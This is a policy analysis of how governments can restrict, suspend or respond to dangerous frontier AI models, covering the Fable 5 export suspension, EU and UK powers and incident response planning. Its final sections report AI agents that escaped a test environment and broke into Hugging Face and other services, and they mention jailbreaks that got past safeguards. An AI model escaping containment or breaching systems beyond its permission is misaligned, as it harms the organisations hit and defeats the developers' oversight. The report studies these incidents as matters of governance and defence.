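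Theft of a model's weights would remove defenders' head start. The thief could use the model at once, without account checks or monitoring by the developer, who might not notice the theft for months. Developers also keep models that are stronger than any on sale, as Anthropic did in late 2026, so the thief could temporarily have a better model than almost every defender. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag don't account for theft. A government that wants to allow for it has to start repairs when a developer first observes a dangerous ability internally.

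A foreign developer that overtook the American companies would create a similar problem. American and British agencies would get no early access to its model, and their defenders would have to search for flaws with weaker ones. Their existing repairs would still help, unlike any agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The case for resilience over restriction

Some researchers conclude that governments should put much more effort into defences than into controlling models. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that once one company has built a model with a given ability, the cost of reproducing it falls rapidly, so controls would have to become more and more intrusive to stop the spread. She wants governments to prepare during the period before an ability spreads, which she calls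 an "adaptation buffer".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudulent email can look like an honest one until somebody sends it to a victim. They would therefore put the main defences where the harm happens, such as in email filters. They also worry that limiting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

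The measured patching rates support this argument for most machines, which can be safe within two or three months of a repair. Open-weight models have recently needed longer than that to catch up on cyber abilities. But the last 9% of machines would stay exposed however long the head start was, and many of them may belong to organisations with no security staff. Keeping a dangerous ability away from attackers may be these organisations' only short-term protection.

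Restricting access to a model also gives defenders time to repair and protect systems. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026, attackers could have searched Firefox for flaws at the same time as Mozilla. Toner's argument allows for such delays, since an adaptation buffer is useful only while it lasts, but she objects to policies that treat the delay as a permanent solution.

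When a developer releases a model early, it earns the revenue, while hospitals and water companies pay for the extra repairs. A government that favours resilience without funding it makes the organisations least able to afford these repairs pay for them. The executive order comes close to doing this, because it asks CISA to help small utilities but gives the agency no new money.

The right length for a restriction on access to a model depends on how quickly defenders can act. A browser maker with paid engineers can do a lot in three months, so a longer restriction would mostly deprive other defenders of the model. Replacing old encryption and stockpiling vaccines and masks both take years. When a model's abilities call for defences like these, even a long restriction would probably end before the defenders had finished, so they need to start before the model exists.

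## Legal powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

A government can keep a model away from attackers for a while if the developer agrees to hold it back. If the developer refuses, or has already released the model, the government needs a legal power to block or withdraw it. The best evidence so far of how such a power works is from June 2026, when the US government used export law to force two models off the market.

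### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 for defensive work, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). American officials and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026).

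Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complied with the directive but argued that if one narrow weakness justified a recall, no developer could release anything new.

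The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts may describe the same conversations, since officials could easily have heard a refusal if the company thought the problem was trivial.

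Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. His account is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's findings had little influence.

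On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it, but Fable 5 stayed off. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

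The published terms for the models' return are vague. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which he based the decision to lift the restrictions on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with the wrong people. According to DW, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused trouble.

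Anthropic gave more detail about its own commitments. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to warn officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not appear to have published its own verdict. If Anthropic's account is correct, the government's testers rated the old safeguards highly even though a weakness in them had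 prompted the shutdown.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted by sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Commerce had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

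The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

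Both grounds require an export. Sending a model's weights to a server in Shanghai would clearly be one. Showing the weights to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco probably would be too, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Customer use is different because the customer types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

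Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange does not release the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

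Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through its answers. In distillation, a rival developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing. But the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers as an export because someone could laboriously extract its ability from them, when object code is exempt despite a similar risk.

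Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer containing a working cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That could justify restricting some answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

The military-intelligence ground also fits poorly. Foreign spies surely want a model that is good at hacking, and Mayer Brown accepts that the worry has a factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. A narrower order would have been easier to defend in court but also easier to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer could lie about being in Canada.

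Other lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they are meant to govern. This argument is persuasive for model weights, but it applies less clearly to customers who use a model without ever receiving its weights.

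No judge has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order, partly because it exceeded the department's powers under the 2018 act. The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore send another such letter while its legality remains unsettled, and the developer that receives it would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

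Export law also has a gap for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The regulations exempt software that its makers have widely distributed, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped these controls. A developer could therefore need a licence only for the models that it can still switch off.

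### Acting after release without a prepared procedure

The government's June order restricted a model three days after its release, and by midnight nobody could use it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. In this case the model ran on its developer's servers, which were enough of a chokepoint for the order to work.

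The order was also poorly targeted. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were meant to use it with fewer safeguards. Its wording would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British hospital from it. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, which hid this disparity but increased the loss to defenders. Axios reported that the shutdown also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

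Whether a suspension is worth such losses depends on what attackers can use instead. Suppose that switching a model off for three weeks costs its users $300 million, and that a major attack carried out with its help would cost $30 billion. The suspension pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than one percentage point:

$300 million ÷ $30 billion = 0.01

If attackers can get this help only from this model, suspending it might lower the chance of an attack from 2% to nearly zero, which would easily justify the cost. If they can get the same help from a rival's model, the chance might fall only to 1.8%. The suspension would then cost five times as much as the harm it prevents.

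Anthropic's evidence pointed to the second situation. The company found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Officials still had reason to worry, because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and a better way around those safeguards could have unlocked far more. Anthropic said no tester had found a method that worked broadly, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

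A published scale for scoring jailbreaks would have helped both sides argue about this. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were sound. A company has an interest in low scores for its own model, so the scale would be more useful if CAISI or AISI did the scoring.

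Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their questions show how much the department had left undecided or unexplained. They asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence and given the company a chance to fix the problem, what would have to change before the model could return, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

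Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. Such letters don't need formal approval from the state, defence and energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping their review saved time, which could be the right choice in a real emergency. But a state department official might have asked what would happen to allied defenders, and a defence official why Mythos 5 was on the list.

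Before the next case, a government could decide which agency checks a report, how soon the developer sees the evidence, and when a suspension expires unless someone renews it. It could also prepare milder steps than a shutdown. Fable 5 returned once it had a filter that blocks certain requests and passes them to an older model. Anthropic might have been able to add a rougher version on the first evening, which would have blocked nearly all security work but kept the model available for other uses.

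Every safeguard has some weakness, as Reddie points out, so a rule requiring suspension for any jailbreak would apply to every model. Even with this kind of preparation, officials would have to judge how serious a weakness must be to justify suspension, and in June they had no agreed way to do so.

### Other American powers

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) rules out using the order's review provisions as authority for compulsory licensing. The letter required a licence but did not breach the order. In the Federal Register text, section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Cooperating with the voluntary review therefore gives a developer no legal protection against a later export letter.

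When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's route. This warning probably makes companies more likely to take part. It also makes their participation less voluntary, and it relies on a power that no court has confirmed.

Officials can often get what they want without legal power, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 showed later in June. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that once most companies join a voluntary scheme, the rest may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. It cited California's certification of companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how government purchasing rules can set expectations for a whole market. But an informal request gives the company no formal decision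 to appeal and Congress little to examine.

Refusing to buy a model is a weaker tool. A government can keep the model out of its own offices, and a developer that wants public contracts may change its behaviour. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not stop the company from selling its models to everyone else. The dispute also made the June order harder to trust. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials may have acted purely out of concern about security, but they couldn't show it because there was no published standard.

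Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead write a public rule, using a category of its control list for newly controlled items. The rule would describe the technical features that worry the government, so that developers could check their own models against them. It would still be open to doubts about whether remote use counts as an export, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

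### European and British powers

The EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, or reduce a serious risk from it (Article 93). Before making this request, the Commission can evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, and the developer has to provide access (Article 92). A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

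European law also gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. A weakness of the European power is that developers don't need approval before they release a model, so the Commission will usually act afterwards. Another is that it can take a model off the market only in the EU, so someone outside Europe could still use an American model to attack a European hospital.

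Britain has no equivalent. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI found a serious risk that it would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan, the AI minister, named no such power in his answer, as republished by Parallel Parliament. He said that Britain regulates AI at the point of use, and cited the Procurement Act 2023, which allows risky suppliers to be excluded from public contracts, and laws on chemical and biological incidents. Those laws can be used to punish a terrorist or keep a model out of a ministry, but a warning from AISI would not stop the model's release.

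Narayan defended the same approach in the Commons in May, in an exchange republished by Westminster Brief. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, because AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcing the law afterwards can at least deter others from producing such images, but it would do little to remedy the harm from a biological attack.

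The government then began to add powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. Amendments from August would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove that supplier's products if already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that ministers could do this without naming the supplier. The powers were modelled on Britain's removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. They would protect a power station, for example, from an untrustworthy AI system that it uses, which is a different danger from an attacker using a capable one.

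Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and even data centres, in an emergency. He called such powers a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). These powers could stop a runaway system in a British data centre, but the leading models mostly run on computers abroad.

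On 12 October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government proposed another clause for the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), however, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model. She also complained that Parliament had about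 one day to examine the clause.

Even on that reading, the clause would let ministers demand tests but give them no clear power to stop a release. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British arrangements.

Where the developer is based explains much of the difference between these powers:

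| Power | Can it delay a release? | Can it withdraw a model? | Can it stop an attacker in a third country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | yes, if courts accept the legal theory | yes, on the same condition | yes, while the model runs on American servers |
| Executive Order 14409 | only if the developer agrees | no | only if the developer agrees |
| EU AI Act | only in the EU | only in the EU | no |
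| UK procurement law | no | only from public contracts | no |
| UK supplier amendments of August 2026 | no | only from critical sectors | no |

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He was right that Britain could not stop an American release, but the United States could, so his argument applies much less there.

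### Proposals for a power to stop a release

In an essay in early June, days before he received Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under Amodei's proposal, Commerce would have needed an independent assessment before it acted.

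That would have been fairer to Anthropic, but an attacker with a real jailbreak could do a lot of damage while the assessors worked. A law could let the government suspend a model for a few days on its own judgment, and for longer only if an outside assessor agreed. AISI's four days of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra show that testers can work that fast.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their companies. The law would let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one.

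The power over training covers risks that release rules cannot, because a developer can use a model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. But it would be harder to use well, because officials would have to judge a model before it exists, based on its predecessors and the developer's plans. The waiting period is easier to administer, since an inspector can check whether a company is using a particular model for research. The rule would still need a definition of "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

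The British committee wants measures including specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. It also wants an international convention on AI safety, and is gathering evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one. A duty to prevent harm would spare Parliament from having to predict each danger. But courts would usually apply it after something had gone wrong, so it would complement a power to stop a release rather than replace it.

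### The dispute over voluntary and mandatory review

Supporters of voluntary review can point to AISI, which has tested leading models since 2023 without any power to demand access to them. Companies that take part willingly may send engineers and explain how a model works, whereas a company under a legal duty may supply only the minimum and involve its lawyers. Tests also change faster than laws. A statute that named a particular cyber range in January 2026 would have been out of date by the summer. If testers are short of staff, as CAISI has been, a duty to wait for them could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

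British ministers also fear losing access to models. Constantin reported that officials worry AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. These figures are only weak evidence that frontier AI regulation reduces access. Britain had no frontier AI law when its releases were delayed or withheld, though other rules, such as those on data protection, may have contributed. The EU's rate was only four percentage points higher. Even if few releases are affected overall, there could still be a long wait for a model that defenders badly need.

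Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers would have to weigh the burden of a test against losing British customers, and most might well accept a short test. They would be less likely to accept a long delay, or a rule that stopped them from releasing a model anywhere until Britain approved it.

Mandatory review is most useful when cooperation fails. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the public authorities disagree about a model's safety. A developer can also release a model without giving it to AISI for testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Competition gives even a cautious company a reason to hurry, because it may lose customers if it holds a model back for a month and a rival does not. A law that requires every company to wait removes that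 disadvantage.

A law can protect developers too. After the suspension, Anthropic asked for rules set in law by Congress and applied equally to every frontier developer. Such a law could entitle a company to see the evidence against it, get a decision by a deadline and appeal, none of which the June letter provided. According to Constantin, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also wants testing before release to become normal, which suggests that support for it extends well beyond people who distrust the industry.

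Opponents of government control doubt that officials would use the power well. Their best example is the June order, in which the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people during a feud with the company. The government cited a weakness in the model but never publicly showed that it was serious. A permanent power would give every later administration the same opportunity. It also would not stop the release of an open-weight model from China, so American customers might wait for a safe domestic model while attackers used a foreign one.

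When Amodei published his November plan, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford assessors, embedded evaluators and a compliance department, while a start-up with 50 employees may not be able to. A compulsory wait between models would also help whoever is ahead when the rule takes effect. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that rivals who agree on little else see the same danger, or that the established companies share an interest in keeping others out.

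Lawmakers can reduce that risk by exempting small companies, as California does with its duty to report on internal models, though very few companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway. The largest developers could still influence the tests, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject, and Anthropic has offered the government its own evaluations and tools. A regulator that relied on such help would need enough of its own staff to notice when a test favoured the company that wrote it.

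In June, Sacks defended the government's order to stop an Anthropic model, calling it a last resort. One can consistently support a rare emergency power and oppose permanent rules, because permanent rules burden every release. But Anthropic could negotiate the model's return in under three weeks because it had lawyers, engineers and contacts throughout the administration. A start-up that received the same order might have run out of money before the government told it what to fix.

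## Response plans and exercises for harm after release

When the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, officials had not yet settled the conditions for the models' return. Governments can use a response plan to settle such questions before an emergency. The plan matters most when earlier preparations have failed and an attack is under way.

### What a usable plan settles

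A plan needs a trigger, an event that obliges someone to act. A duty officer can act on something observable, such as the same break-in technique turning up in three hospitals on one day, or a developer reporting that someone has copied its model's weights. "A serious AI incident" is a poor trigger because the first sign is often an ordinary-looking break-in, and investigators may need days to find out that a model was involved.

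The plan also has to name one department to lead, because somebody has to choose between competing priorities within hours. The police may want to watch the attacker for a while, the cyber agency will want to get the hospital running again, and testers may want the model left on so they can study it.

That person needs working telephone numbers at the developers and at the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Suppose a decision needs six people in different organisations, and each of them answers within an hour 90% of the time. If their availability is independent, the chance of reaching all six is:

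0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If each has a deputy who is just as easy to reach, the chance of reaching any one organisation rises to 99%, and the chance of reaching all six rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%.

A developer's records of what users typed may be the only evidence linking an attack to an account. If the developer deletes them after 30 days and a hospital takes 45 days to notice an intruder, investigators may be unable to trace the break-in. Officials and developers can agree before an incident on how to preserve records quickly and how much of them the government may read.

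The plan should list the actions officials and developers can take, starting with mild ones. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early paper on this by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes options for developers that range from restricting particular users to switching off the whole model. The three researchers advised developers to warn business customers in advance that this could happen. Their framework covers only models that the developer still controls. With an open-weight model, officials can warn likely victims, disconnect vulnerable equipment and ask cloud companies to close an attacker's accounts, but anyone else with a copy can keep using the model.

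All these actions can hurt bystanders. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, told a NIST workshop that companies should work out beforehand what they can isolate without stopping their own operations, and what harm could result from doing nothing. In *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, Saul (2026) attributes good responses more to this preparation than to speed.

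Somebody also has to speak to the public, often before investigators know the cause. During the encryption scare of December 2026, even specialists struggled to judge the danger. The plan also needs conditions for ending the emergency response, such as two weeks without new victims and a repair that an outside tester has checked. Without them, officials may keep an emergency restriction in place for as long as they feel nervous.

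### How far general emergency plans reach

Since 2016, a US presidential directive, PPD-41, has put the FBI in charge of investigating major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give federal agencies standard steps for handling break-ins and software flaws.

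Much of this would still work after an attack by an AI agent. In an alert on 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers' new AI tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more organisations (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). A hospital would therefore follow roughly the same steps, with less time for each. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on AISI's simulated network took a little over five hours, so a hospital that waits for a meeting the next morning might start responding after the attacker has finished. A plan to send a team of experts to each victim would also fail if there were 50 victims at once.

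The general plans work less well when the AI system itself is the problem. NIST's standard guide to cyber incidents, last revised in 2025, is for incident response teams in every kind of organisation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguished cases in which an AI system is the victim from those in which it deceives people for an attacker or a defender. A network team that knows how to protect a system from an intruder may have no procedure for when a company's own AI agent starts making unauthorised payments.

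According to Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to existing response doctrine. This is sensible, since hospital staff will not consult two manuals in an emergency. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on the subject in May 2026, but in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed two tasks as future work: updating the standard guide and more clearly dividing responsibilities between those who develop a model, those who build it into products and those who use it. *AI Incident Response* (2026), published in March by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, covers some of this, with sections on the duties of providers and customers and on communicating with regulators. Companies can adopt that framework, but it cannot assign responsibilities to government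 departments.

CISA also has to hear about attacks before it can coordinate a response. Once a detailed rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA had missed the legal deadline for that rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Even under the rule, an attacker who moved at the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could get through 13 such networks, one after another, in the 72 hours allowed for reporting, and could attack many more by running several copies of the model.

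The FBI is using persuasion to get possible intrusions reported sooner. According to Zurier, on 1 December its director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step programme called Countershift, which aims partly to simplify reporting and alert the right people immediately.

In February 2026, a British MP asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for a loss of control over AI. Narayan, the AI minister, answered on 5 March by describing research. AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and whether they were inclined to misbehave, and it was distributing up to £27 million to outside projects on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. His answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, mentions no lead department, plan or exercise. In 2025, a minister told the Lords, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that the government keeps a register of AI risks to national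 security, the economy and society. The register may prompt departments to make plans, but duty officers would still need instructions on whom to call.

Britain could build on its general emergency system, which assigns a lead department to each kind of emergency. Ministers meet in a crisis committee known as COBR for the worst ones, and the NCSC helps victims of major cyberattacks. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, the health department and the NCSC would broadly know what to do. It is much less clear who would lead if an agent were copying itself between rented servers in several countries and had not yet harmed anyone in Britain.

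### Who noticed the escaped agents of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows that even identifying whose model is responsible can be hard. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, was also involved.

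Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) recounts that the company used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in hours instead of days. The next few days went as follows, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected.
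- On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began cancelling the passwords and keys involved.
- On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys that it had found. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

The victim had warned the public four days before the developer knew it was responsible. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also got into four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

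OpenAI had a warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. In early July, according to its report, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. A plan to stop testing after such an event might have prevented the break-in, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response.

Willison's timeline does not mention anyone telling a government, though OpenAI may have done so privately. If an agency had heard about the incident on 16 July, it could have looked for other victims while the two companies were still working out what had happened.

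Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models under test had broken into real organisations that summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the leading developers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Johnson does not report who detected Anthropic's case or when its victims heard about it. Anthropic's visa applications show that such notice can take months.

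If those researchers are roughly right, developers have missed many more escapes than they have disclosed. A duty to report within 72 hours does little about incidents that developers haven't noticed, so victims also need a way to report them.

### The American guidance of October 2026

Three American agencies responded to the summer's incidents with voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides the work into five stages and ten practices:

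| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | design technical controls; make the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

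*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It particularly concerns unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, but companies that deploy highly capable agents may also find it useful. In its announcement on 20 October, the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

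The agencies advise developers to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, score its severity and write response plans for particular scenarios. Staff should then rehearse the whole process, including any required reports. Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, which would help a future victim in Hugging Face's position. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks.

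The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one. Aviation authorities have learned a great deal from near-misses, partly because they are far more common than crashes. A developer has less reason to report a near-miss than an incident, since people outside the company may never find out about it.

The agencies left a common severity scale to future work. Until they produce one, each developer can use its own, so one company may treat as minor an event that another would report to the government the same evening. A common scale is more urgent because the White House task force separately demanded incident reports, also in October.

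NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information from a formal report to a designated authority. A government needs both, because engineers will talk more freely about a problem they only partly understand if they are not making an official report, but only an official report puts a named agency on notice that it may have to act.

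Cybersecurity writers have criticised the guidance for neglecting victims, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves them dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, but this advice is voluntary, so a hospital could not use it to obtain the developer's records if the developer refused.

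Johnson also reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on small research organisations, such as METR, to examine their models and investigate incidents, instead of hiring established incident response firms. Investigating an escaped agent requires both the response firms' skill in preserving evidence and tracing intruders and METR's much greater knowledge of why a model might behave as it did.

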